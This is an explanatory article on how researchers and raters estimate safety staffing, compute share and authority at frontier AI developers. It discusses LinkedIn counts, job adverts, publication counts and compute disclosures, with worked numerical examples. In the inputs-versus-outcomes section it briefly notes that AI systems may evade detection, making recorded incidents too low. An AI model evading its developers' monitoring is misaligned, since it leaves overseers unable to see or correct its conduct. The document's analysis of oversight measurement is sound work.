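# Measuring and externally tracking safety capacity at AI developers

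## What safety capacity is and why outsiders try to measure it

Safety capacity is the staff, compute, money and authority that an AI developer devotes to finding and reducing the risks of its AI systems. (Compute is the processing work that AI chips do when a company trains, tests, studies or runs a model.) Interest in it centres on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies publish long reports on how their models behave in tests. They publish far less about how many people ran the tests, or whether anyone among them could have stopped a release. Researchers, journalists and rating organisations therefore try to estimate safety capacity from outside, mostly through five indicators:

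- Headcount is the number of people who work on safety, preferably in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time workers count as one. Analysts often divide it by a stated total, such as all employees.
- Compute share is the compute that goes to safety work, divided by a stated total such as all research and development compute.
- Budget is the money a developer spends on safety. It overlaps with headcount and compute, since salaries and chips make up much of the bill.
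- The authority of safety leads is the power of the people formally responsible for safety research, testing or risk decisions, above all the power to delay or block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Attrition is the number of staff who leave a safety group in a period, divided by the group's average size in that period.

The nuclear industry uses a broader concept, "organisational capability". The Safety Directors Forum's *Organisational Capability Working Group* applies the term to all the attributes that let a licensed operator understand and control its hazards, and describes the lack of it as a common theme in major accidents, including Bhopal and Fukushima. These attributes include skill and habits of mind as well as the number of staff. The five indicators cover only what can be observed from outside the company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026),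 which grades developers twice a year, acknowledges that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

### Who wants the figures

Most of what the public knows about the risks of frontier AI comes from the companies that build it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves. Even outside evaluators whom a company invites in can't publish everything they learn. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with staff so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic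 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers.

That review concerned the speed of research, but figures on safety capacity are sensitive for similar reasons. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for tracking how AI changes AI research and rates how sensitive each one is. It rates the split of compute between activities "high", because this exposes a company's resources relative to its competitors, and researcher headcount "moderate to high".

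Regulators want such figures because they cannot enforce a rule about something they cannot observe. In 2024, Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites that call and notes that outsiders can detect and quantify compute but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, already require disclosure of compute.

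Investors also have a reason to care, because they would bear part of the cost of a serious failure, and Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in November 2026. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to report how they split their compute in financial disclosures, where false statements carry liability. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, argue that outside funders of safety research who ignore the companies' own work may pay to duplicate it. They also expect a good reputation for safety to help a company recruit, so researchers choosing an employer could use figures that test that reputation.

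Some of the demand for measurement now comes from the developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs more information, gives a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, and announces a plan to embed outside evaluators to monitor such metrics. Until those evaluators report, the figures remain self-reported, and nobody outside the company has checked them against its records.

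### Capacity as an assumption in a safety case

Safety cases provide a more technical reason to track capacity. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers use it to decide whether to proceed. A case consists of objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds, including assumptions about how well the safeguards work.

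The paper sketches a safety case for a model open to anyone with a free online account. One safeguard is an AI assistant that watches how people use the model and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. If the company then halved the team that reads the flags, the model and the document would be unchanged, but the argument would rest on a premise that might be false. The sketch also requires a new safety case once the model has improved beyond a set buffer, which assumes that the company still has staff to notice the improvement and write the new case.

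Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs in the safety case itself. *Safety cases for frontier AI* insists that a case must ultimately be about outcomes, so adequate staffing can be one of its assumptions but can never prove a system safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want the case to cover more of it. They come from the older field of safety assurance, where engineers maintain a case from the start of development until the system is retired, and they criticise AI researchers for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They read earlier work by Hilton and others as implying that arguments from organisational culture matter only for systems of low capability. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. If they are right, a large cut to a safety team is a reason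 to reopen the case.

Other industries already check whether such assumptions still hold. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes these as a systematic way to gather possible violations of a safety case's claims. For an AI developer, one such indicator could be the time between an automated flag and a human review.

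British nuclear regulation goes furthest. *LC 36*, an inspection guide from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), states that a site licence requires the operator to maintain adequate money and staff for safe operation and to control any reorganisation that may affect safety. ONR can order a reorganisation to stop. Operators also keep a "nuclear baseline", which ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* defines as their means of demonstrating that their structure, staffing and competencies are and remain sufficient. Inspectors can use this baseline to spot a large cut that management has split into several small ones. Outsiders who track AI companies have to build their own baseline before they can say that safety capacity has shrunk.

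### What counts as safety work

Building one starts with deciding whose work to include. The candidates are quite different jobs:

- alignment research, which tries to make models act as their developers intend
- interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model
- dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or break into a computer system
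- misuse safeguards, such as classifiers that block harmful requests
- security, which protects the model itself from theft
- trust and safety, which deals with abuse by users
- policy, which covers safety rules inside the company and relations with governments

Each published scheme defines safety work differently. Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted technical research into eleven categories and left out corrections to models already in use, technical tools against model theft, and work to make society more resilient. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies about teams focused primarily on technical safety research, and asks them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team, including trust and safety, and exclude legal and business staff. Dean and Larsen's rule, which they apply to compute, is the strictest. They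 count work with any positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also makes models safer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, shows how much a measure of safety work depends on the definition chosen. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more useful. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists it as an example of product safety, while most of it would presumably count as capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's rule. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers from three leading companies for January 2022 to July 2024, and the largest category, with 31 papers, was built around such feedback. Excluding that category would cut the count of safety papers by 39% without any change in the companies' work. Delaney and colleagues themselves say there is no clear boundary between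 safety and capabilities research.

Work that fits more than one category also needs a rule for where to count it. Delaney and colleagues assigned each paper to the category that fit it best, and the Future of Life Institute asks companies to count each person once, by primary team. These rules prevent double counting but can leave out some safety work. Under the Institute's rule, an engineer on a model-training team who spends two days a week on safety is not counted as safety staff at all.

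### Inputs, processes and outcomes

Staff, compute and money are inputs. The tests a company runs and the launches it blocks are processes, and incidents, or their absence, are outcomes. Safety capacity consists almost entirely of inputs. Authority is harder to classify because the power to block a launch is an input but using it is a process, and a safety lead may hold that power for years without using it.

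Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for oversight, by which they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Oversight capacity is the expertise, labour and tools available for the job. Oversight achieved may be lower, because a company can skip reviews out of thrift or negligence. What they ultimately care about is the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

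The need for safety work can grow while capacity stays the same. If AI agents start to produce several times as much code, a review team of constant size will cover a smaller fraction of it, but a headcount chart would not show that drop in coverage.

Outcomes would be better evidence than inputs if outsiders could measure them well. But the number of incidents a company records depends on how hard it looks for them. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems may evade detection, which would make the recorded number too low, and a developer that hires more people to monitor its models may well report more incidents than a careless rival. The Future of Life Institute grades "demonstrated safety outcomes" in one of its six domains, relying mainly on benchmark tests and documented incidents, and says that this likely understates the true scope of harm. For the catastrophic risks that worry many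 safety researchers, the outcome would come too late to be a useful measurement. Outsiders therefore go back to measuring inputs, which exist before anything has gone wrong.

### The steps of an estimate

Anyone estimating safety capacity has to define the category, choose a total to compare it with, find a source, fill the gaps, and publish. The first two steps can change the answer more than any later refinement. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, 500 of them research staff. Sixty researchers work on alignment, interpretability and dangerous-capability testing, and another 60 work on misuse safeguards. Outside research, 80 more employees work in security, trust and safety, and policy.

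| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of all employees | Share of research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and capability testing | 60 | 3% | 12% |
| The same, plus misuse safeguards | 120 | 6% | 24% |
| The same, plus security, trust and safety, and policy | 200 | 10% | no proper ratio |

Every percentage in the table is correct. The last cell has no percentage because 80 of the 200 people are not research staff, so the numerator would include people the denominator leaves out.

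A company can easily compile headcount from its personnel records. Outsiders rely on proxies, such as LinkedIn profiles for staff and hiring or dollar spending for compute, though Chan and colleagues note that spending will not show in any detail how a company used its chips. Outsiders can also ask companies directly, but this works only when companies answer, as five of the nine that the Future of Life Institute surveyed in 2026 did.

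Outsiders also have to make assumptions to fill gaps in the public data. Some employees have no public profile, and many job titles don't show what the person works on. Companies also leave some safety research unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues analyzed which kinds a company has commercial or regulatory reasons to pursue. *safety blogs* estimated how much of three companies' published research concerns safety, and filled its gaps statistically. It collected the titles and dates of 378 posts and papers, used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety, and fitted a curve for each company, assuming that the share of safety work changes continuously over time.

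Anyone who publishes a measure of safety capacity should also publish the method. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish an error rate, the discrepancies an auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects not classified as capabilities work, so that readers can judge the classification themselves. Outside estimates are usually more modest. Olson (2026) calls the staffing figures behind the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* a "rough estimate". Delaney and colleagues discovered after release that faulty code had excluded relevant papers, so they issued a correction and kept the original available.

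### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if two people who apply it separately get about the same answer. Safety headcounts often fail this test because counters disagree about whom to include. The forum post *ai safety field growth analysis 2025*, which counts people in the wider safety field, listed 25 full-time equivalents at one organization. A commenter who worked there objected, estimating that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant, which would reduce the count to about six. The commenter also asked why the post included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

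A measure is valid if it tracks safety work, which is a separate question from whether it is reliable. An automated count of publications can be highly reliable, since anyone who runs the same script on the same titles should get much the same result, and still mislead. *how much of ai labs research is safety* reports a clear fall in safety's share of Anthropic's publications, but suggests that the company may be doing as much safety research as before while the people who build its products have started to publish more.

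Changes in headcount or compute don't necessarily reflect changes in safety capacity. Chan and colleagues note that funding cycles, the labour market and changes of strategy all affect headcount, and that more efficient methods can reduce the compute an activity needs without reducing the activity. ONR tells nuclear inspectors that filled posts are "not sufficient" and that they should confirm the people in post can realistically do the job.

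Publishing a measure can also make it less reliable. Dean and Larsen expect that once companies have to disclose how they split compute between safety and capabilities, some capabilities work will be counted as safety work, which they think can happen without explicit deception. Headcounts are at least as easy to distort, because a company can increase its reported safety staff by renaming a team.

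## Counting safety staff

Outsiders can count people more easily than compute or money, because staff have public profiles, sign papers and sometimes talk to reporters. Analysts usually express the result as a safety headcount ratio:

safety headcount ratio = safety staff ÷ all staff in a stated group

Both figures should refer to the same date.

Suppose a firm has 4,000 staff, 1,000 of them in research. The research staff include 60 alignment researchers and 90 engineers who evaluate models or build safeguards. Another 200 people, outside research, work in trust and safety or in security. A critic could divide the 60 alignment researchers by all 4,000 staff and report 1.5%. The firm's press office could divide the 150 safety people in research by the 1,000 research staff and report 15%. Both figures would be accurate. Other defensible choices give 3.75% (150 of 4,000), 6% (60 of 1,000) and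 8.75% (350 of 4,000).

The tenfold range would matter less if every company's ratio rose and fell together, since rankings would survive. They don't, because companies differ in how much of their workforce does research. Compare that firm with a smaller one:

| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Research staff | 1,000 | 800 |
| Alignment, evaluation and safeguards staff | 150 | 80 |
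| Share of all staff | 3.75% | 6.7% |
| Share of research staff | 15% | 10% |

The smaller firm looks almost twice as committed to safety as the larger one when safety staff are measured as a share of all staff, but a third less committed when they are measured as a share of research staff. The ranking reverses only because the larger firm employs 3,000 people outside research.

Safety research staff as a share of all research staff is the cleaner measure of how a developer divides its research effort, since hiring salespeople doesn't change it. Security and trust and safety teams protect the whole business, so it makes more sense to measure them as a share of all staff. Either way, the raw numbers should appear beside the percentage so that readers can calculate other ratios.

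Part-time work and automation complicate both figures. If 40 of the 90 engineers spend half their time on products, the 150 people amount to 130 full-time equivalents, and the share falls from 15% to 13%. Headcounts also leave out the AI agents that now do some of the work.

### Olson's and McAleese's counts

Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026 compared the number of safety staff at the leading developers with their total workforce, and suggested that the safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Her figures are behind a paywall and circulate second-hand. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the column, reports roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat also says the counting method is undisclosed and the term "safety role" is undefined.

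The 3.4% share would still be low if the count had missed a fair number of people. With a total of 11,000 staff, the true share would reach 10% only if the four companies had 1,100 safety staff, about two-thirds of whom the count would have missed. Changing the definition of safety staff could affect the share much more. In the invented firm, adding the evaluation, safeguards, trust-and-safety and security staff to the alignment researchers raised the share almost sixfold. Without knowing which of these jobs Olson included, a reader can't tell whether 3.4% is a low estimate of a broad category or a decent estimate of a narrow one.

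The average also covers very different companies. According to reports cited by Mentat, xAI has two or three people on its safety team and OpenAI has roughly 200. If both numbers are part of the 373, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, and OpenAI has more safety staff than Anthropic. That would surprise many people who follow these companies, and it may only mean that the numbers come from sources that define safety staff differently.

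OpenAI's total headcount was also likely to change. Mentat notes that three days after the column, reports appeared that the company planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If a company doubles its staff and expands its safety team by half, the share of its staff working on safety falls by a quarter, even though the safety team has 50% more people. Whether safety capacity has fallen depends on the kind of safety work. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes about as many people whether 500 or 2,000 colleagues are selling it, but more customers mean more misuse to catch.

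In a 2025 forum post on the growth of the AI safety field, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure comes from a spreadsheet of 70 organisations. McAleese found the organisations with Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

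This method doesn't suit large companies well, because most of their employees don't work on safety. One of McAleese's approaches for these companies was to infer the number of staff from the research agenda and published output, including only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This gave an estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. By the same count, the UK government's AI Security Institute had 50 technical staff.

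One commenter was surprised at how small the Anthropic and Google DeepMind numbers were. McAleese replied that they could be too low because both companies had grown rapidly, and that many more employees might work on safety some of the time. Another commenter objected that the post measured how many people work at safety organisations, while academics and company researchers may work full time on AI safety without belonging to one. McAleese agreed. The same commenter added that some people at safety organisations don't work on safety, but thought this overcount was smaller than the undercount.

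The spreadsheet also lists one research group, Apart Research, twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. It gives a single staff figure for each organisation, with no history. McAleese fitted an exponential curve in which technical staff grow by 21% a year, but this growth seems to come from the founding of new organisations. If Anthropic's safety staff had tripled since 2021, the curve would not show it.

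Careful counts of safety staff can differ widely. McAleese's spreadsheets list 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined, 85 in technical roles and 20 in governance. Olson's reported total for the same three companies, about six months later, is roughly 370 after subtracting the two or three people at xAI. The companies were hiring, but a 3.5-fold increase in half a year is hard to believe, so most of the gap must come from differences in method. Putting both numbers on one chart would suggest a boom in safety hiring that probably never happened.

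### Errors in professional profiles

Company headcounts are usually based on LinkedIn profiles, where people enter their own employer, job title and dates. People Data Labs' *Exploring Employee Headcount Accuracy* describes the basic procedure, which is to match each profile to a company and count the matches. People Data Labs sells a rival dataset, so it has an interest in finding fault with LinkedIn, but its examples are specific.

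In July 2024, LinkedIn listed 839 employees at Anthropic. People Data Labs looked at the end of that list and found about 120 profiles with missing or largely irrelevant information. Famous companies attract such profiles. After filtering, People Data Labs counted 483 employees.

That filter removed 356 people, three times as many as the 120 doubtful profiles, so it may well have removed real employees too. For two smaller companies, People Data Labs compared its count with a figure from an investor or a customer, and the numbers were close. It counted 152 people at Anyscale, compared with about 150, and 53 at Privado, compared with nearly 60. It offers no such check for Anthropic. A safety team of 30 there would have been 3.6% of LinkedIn's total or 6.2% of People Data Labs' total. The two sources' growth figures were closer, at 89% over six months on LinkedIn and 75% in the filtered data.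 Profile data are probably better for tracking one company over time than for measuring its size on a given day.

Employee counts can also be wrong because profiles are matched to the wrong company. LinkedIn listed 3,962 employees for Railway, a cloud-computing start-up with roughly 30, because thousands of railway workers, many of them in India, had entered "railway" in their profiles. LinkedIn also includes subsidiaries in a parent company's total, so it listed 146,379 employees for the luxury group LVMH, while People Data Labs counted 4,596 at the parent alone. Counts for Google DeepMind are prone to the same confusion because it belongs to Google and its staff can reasonably list either one as their employer.

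Some employees are missing from LinkedIn altogether. The most direct way to check is to compare profiles with a company's own records, which a lawsuit over pay at the software company Oracle made possible. *The Missing Link?* (Berry, Maloney and Neumark, 2024) reports that about 55% of Oracle's employees could be matched to a LinkedIn profile. The matched employees had a similar gender pay gap to the full workforce, so a sample with many people missing can still be representative in some respects. This may not hold for safety researchers, some of whom may have reasons to avoid publicity.

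Berry and colleagues tested whether LinkedIn data could show the racial and gender make-up of individual companies' workforces. They compared their estimates with census survey data and companies' own reports, and found a much closer match at Meta than at smaller employers, though they caution that Meta was the only large company in the comparison. Safety teams are small, so chance can noticeably distort estimates of their size. Suppose each member of a 60-person team has a 55% chance of having a usable profile. An analyst would expect to find 33 members but could easily find anywhere from 25 to 41. Dividing by the known 55% rate would then give an estimated team size of about 45 to 75, even if the analyst made no mistakes about who works on safety.

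The gaps are also systematic. Revelio Labs, another seller of workforce data, warns that raw profiles do not accurately represent a company's workforce, and it applies weights to correct for occupation and location. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which uses Revelio's data, notes that profiles over-represent technical and white-collar workers, younger people, and larger, more established firms. Revelio also corrects for the delay before people update their profiles, and calibrates both adjustments against headcounts in regulatory filings. This benchmark is missing for developers that are still private because, as People Data Labs points out, only listed companies have to disclose their headcount once a year. Weighting by occupation can correct for too many engineers in the data, but it cannot show which engineers work on alignment.

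Counts of safety staff usually rely on job titles, which vary widely. Berry and colleagues found 24,720 different titles in 57,097 entries for jobs at Meta, and 21,460 of those titles appeared only once. A keyword search for "alignment" or "safety" will miss a researcher whose title is "member of technical staff", which is common at AI companies, and may include a fire safety inspector. A person has to read the entries and decide which ones count, and another reader may decide differently.

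Profile data may also show departures late. Berry and colleagues found fewer departures from Meta in 2023 than the reported layoffs implied. They suspect that some layoffs had not yet taken effect, or that some people don't update their profiles until they have a new job. If so, a safety team that loses a third of its members may appear to be at full strength for months.

People also edit the entries for their past jobs. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly copies of Revelio's data from 2020 to 2026 and found that 19.7% of established American LinkedIn users later edited the title or description of a job they had already left. Such edits cluster around changes of employer, and since 2022 they have increasingly added AI-related language. The paper did not study safety staff in particular. Still, if safety experience helps people get hired,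 some who listed a 2022 job as "research engineer" will by now have changed it to "safety engineer". A historical series built from today's profiles would then overstate the early numbers and understate later growth. Trackers can correct for this by saving a dated copy of the data each month and comparing the copies.

An unreliable method can produce a nearly correct estimate when its errors offset each other. At the larger invented firm, 150 of 4,000 staff, or 3.75%, work on alignment, evaluation or safeguards. Suppose 90% of research staff have profiles but only 60% of other staff do. An analyst finds 900 researchers and 1,800 others, including 135 safety staff, which gives a ratio of 5%. Now suppose a third of those 135 have titles that don't mention safety. The analyst recognises only 90 and reports 3.3%, which is close to the true figure only because the second error offsets most of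 the first. At a second firm with the same true share but more vague titles, the same method could give 2%, and the analyst would mistake a difference in job titles for a difference in commitment to safety.

### Papers, company statements and former staff

Team pages on company websites avoid the title problem, since the company has put the person under a safety heading. They suit small organisations, which often list everyone. Large developers choose whom to feature and have little reason to remove names promptly when people leave. Reorganisations can also remove the safety heading. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI merged its safety work into research under a new vice-president in July 2026. This makes it harder to continue a count by team name.

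Author lists are better evidence that someone has done safety research. But they include outside collaborators, interns and engineers who helped once, so whoever is counting has to check affiliations and perhaps require two or three papers per person. A larger problem is that they omit many people whose work seldom becomes a paper, such as those who maintain misuse filters, review flagged conversations or protect model weights (the files that hold a trained model) from theft. An author count will therefore be higher for a company with an academic style of research than for one that puts the same number of people into safeguards.

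Two incomplete lists can help to estimate the people missing from both. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Say an analyst finds 50 employees on a company's recent safety papers and 80 through profiles, with 32 people on both lists. The profiles caught 32 of the 50 authors, or 64%. If they also caught 64% of the whole team, then:

team size = 50 × 80 ÷ 32 = 125

The method assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for safety staff, because researchers who publish probably also keep fuller LinkedIn profiles, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Both lists also miss engineers who neither publish nor use LinkedIn, and a developer may employ many of them in security. The estimate of 125 is best read as a lower bound, provided that both lists contain only real safety staff.

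Company statements avoid most of these problems, because the company knows whom it employs. But a spokesperson may use whichever definition of safety staff makes the company look best, and answers to raters' surveys are self-reported too. People also treat some figures as official when the company never confirmed them. In December 2025, a database entry credited OpenAI with 650 safety researchers. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI — Safety Researchers* checked the entry in March 2026 and found that the cited source said the numbers "weren't disclosed". The source did mention retention bonuses for about 1,000 employees, but these were spread across applied engineering, scaling and safety.

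Former employees can draw distinctions that can't be drawn from a profile, because they know who did the work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the staff once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. Such an estimate depends on one person's memory and idea of who belonged to the group, and the group may have changed since. It can also leave out new hires, and subtracting only departures from an old headcount will make almost any growing team appear to shrink. In a forum comment listing safety-relevant departures from OpenAI, Lempel warned that the list had no matching record of new hires and that LinkedIn often gives a poor sense of what someone contributed.

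### Job adverts

Job adverts give a more current picture than profiles. A company has to describe the work to attract applicants, and it has to do so in public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected the open roles at leading developers in early March 2026. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted them by type:

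| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Of these, helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

Denain and Hutcheson do not report the share of listings that are for safety roles, but their figures allow a rough ceiling on the number of safety research roles OpenAI was advertising. They count 21 roles in chip development and put these at 3% of the company's listings, which implies about 700 open roles. Research accounts for 7%, or about 50 roles. If Epoch filed safety researchers under research, OpenAI was advertising at most about 50 safety research roles, and presumably far fewer. Roles in security or trust and safety could be in any of the categories that make up the other 93%.

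Job adverts show whom a company wants to hire, so the 7% doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's current staff who do research. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One listing for a "Research Engineer" might lead to ten hires, one or none. Such a listing may also cover safety work without mentioning it, if the company assigns people to teams only after hiring them.

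Departures also make job adverts a less reliable measure of growth, because companies advertise to replace people as well as to expand. Suppose two safety teams each have 50 people. The first loses 15 and advertises 15 jobs to replace them, while the second keeps everyone and advertises 10 jobs to grow to 60. Someone counting only adverts would wrongly conclude that the first team is growing faster.

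Differences in business model make it hard to compare the safety share of job adverts between companies. Google's sales organisation sells Google DeepMind's models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs, and any safety role makes up a larger share of its listings than it would at Anthropic. xAI had 27 open roles in human data work such as labelling, which other developers tend to outsource, and these lower the share of every other kind of role it advertises, including safety. The number of safety adverts, with the text of each one, is more useful than their percentage.

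Denain and Hutcheson found job adverts hard to interpret for existing products because many roles span several products. They consider adverts most informative about new projects. For instance, OpenAI's 15 roles for a consumer device revealed a good deal about what the company was building. Adverts could also reveal new safety work. A first advert for someone to test models for biological risks, or to investigate what AI agents do inside the company, would show that management had approved money for a new kind of work, but not how many people already did it.

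### Counting publications instead of people

A company's published research is another proxy for the size of its safety staff. If a third of what a developer publishes concerns safety, perhaps about a third of its researchers work on it. *how much of ai labs research is safety* tested this approach but described the connection between the measured variable and the real one as dubious.

Of the 378 titles, 59 were posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 were posts from Anthropic's between 2021 and 2025, and 233 were papers from Google DeepMind's index, which began in 2023. Gemini-Flash-3, a Google language model, classified each title by assigning probabilities that it concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no before fitting each company's curve.

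The rounding discards information. If the model gives ten titles a 40% chance each of being about safety, the best guess is that four are, but the method counts none. At 60% each, it counts all ten. A company whose titles are often ambiguous could therefore appear to have far more or far fewer safety staff than it does. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this if the model's probabilities are accurate.

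Small samples are an even bigger problem. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so a single post can move one year's share by 17 percentage points. Anthropic averages about 17 posts a year, and DeepMind nearly 80. Fitting a curve reduces the noise by drawing on neighbouring years, but the companies' 90% confidence intervals still overlapped or nearly did.

The curves showed the safety share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at DeepMind. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone who looked only at current output might rank it level with OpenAI. The data are too weak to support that conclusion, mainly because the three companies publish in different ways.

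Anthropic puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website, and a commenter pointed out that the study had probably covered only the main research page. This could make the share of Anthropic's posts that concern safety look much too low. For example, if 30 of the 86 posts counted were about safety (35%) and the other site held 40 more, all on safety, the true share would be 70 of 126 (56%). If Anthropic had also moved more of its alignment posts to the separate site over time, the main page would show a decline even while the company published more safety research. The author accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

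The author says OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. DeepMind's figure comes from an index of papers rather than a company blog, and the author thinks it reflects researchers' time better than the other two figures do. But another commenter noted that DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models and can publish it freely. Those papers all count as non-safety research and lower DeepMind's safety share, although they aren't evidence of how the company divides the people who work on its most powerful models.

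The same commenter made a more basic objection, that frontier developers rarely publish research that would help others build better models. The author had expected them to publish successful results after about six months. The commenter's account is more plausible for companies in close competition. If it is right, published research overstates safety's share of the work. If a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, all equally productive, and publishes half of its safety results and a tenth of its capabilities results, safety makes up 36% of its publications but 10% of its researchers. Publishing less capabilities work would raise the 36% even if no one changed jobs.

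One suggestion is to use preprints instead of blog posts and weight each by its number of authors. Weighting would keep a two-person note from counting as much as a project with forty authors, so the measure would better reflect the time researchers spend. It would still miss unpublished work.

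## The share of compute and money spent on safety

An experiment uses chips whether or not it leads to a paper, so a developer's compute records cover research that publication counts miss. They also cover the work of AI agents, which headcounts leave out. Analysts express the result as a safety compute share:

safety compute share = compute used for safety work ÷ all compute in a stated total

Suppose a firm has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 to serve customers and 40 for research and development (R&D). Of those 40, 2.4 go to safety work, which is 6% of R&D compute and 2.4% of all compute. If the firm adds 100 units to serve new customers, safety's share of all compute halves to 1.2%, while its share of R&D compute stays at 6%. As with headcount, safety's share of the R&D total is the better guide to a developer's priorities.

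The two shares can also diverge when a company expands its safety work. Suppose the firm doubles safety compute to 4.8 units. If the extra 2.4 units come from capability research, safety takes up 12% of R&D compute. If they come from serving customers, R&D grows to 42.4 units and safety takes up 11.3% of it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models this choice and compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Taking compute from capability research delays better models, which customers would also have used. If those models would improve services by more than a certain threshold, customers lose less when the extra compute comes from current services. Below that threshold, they lose less when some of it comes from capability research as well.

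Real companies also have compute that is neither research nor customer service. Dean and Larsen give an example of the disclosure they want companies to publish. In it, capabilities R&D takes 64% of compute, other R&D (mainly safety research) takes 4%, serving customers takes 19%, safeguard classifiers take 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose data the company then trains on, which Dean and Larsen add to capabilities. An analyst could get at least four safety shares from these numbers:

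| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Other R&D | Capabilities R&D and other R&D | 5.9% |
| Other R&D | All compute | 4% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other R&D and classifiers | All compute except idle chips | 8.6% |

A company also has to choose a unit for measuring compute. Dean and Larsen propose that it log each job's type of work, user, model, chip type and number of chip-hours, and then weight the chip-hours by chip speed. Weighting matters most if safety teams get the older chips. For example, if safety work uses 10,000 hours on old chips and everything else uses 90,000 hours on new chips that are 2.5 times as fast, safety has 10% of the raw chip-hours but only 4.3% of the weighted ones.

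Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error in such figures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to check a cap on capabilities compute. But if the 6% is a share of all compute, the error is larger than the entire 4% for other R&D in their example. An auditor could then confirm that a company had obeyed the cap, but not that it had done any safety research.

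Most recent proposals for classifying compute are meant to slow AI development, which affects what they count as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their projects. They would rather classify harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work, and they care little about activities that need few chips. They note that a rule classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet their criteria, but they prefer a narrower one, partly because it lets companies use their remaining compute for safety. They suggest dropping the narrower rule's exemption for some safety work if the rule proves hard to apply. These choices make sense for limiting the pace of development, but they will usually produce a low estimate of how much safety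 research a company does.

### Anthropic's snapshot of July 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of the share of its AI R&D compute that goes to safety research, how much of its AI research AI performs, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Safety research took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D between 13 and 20 July, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

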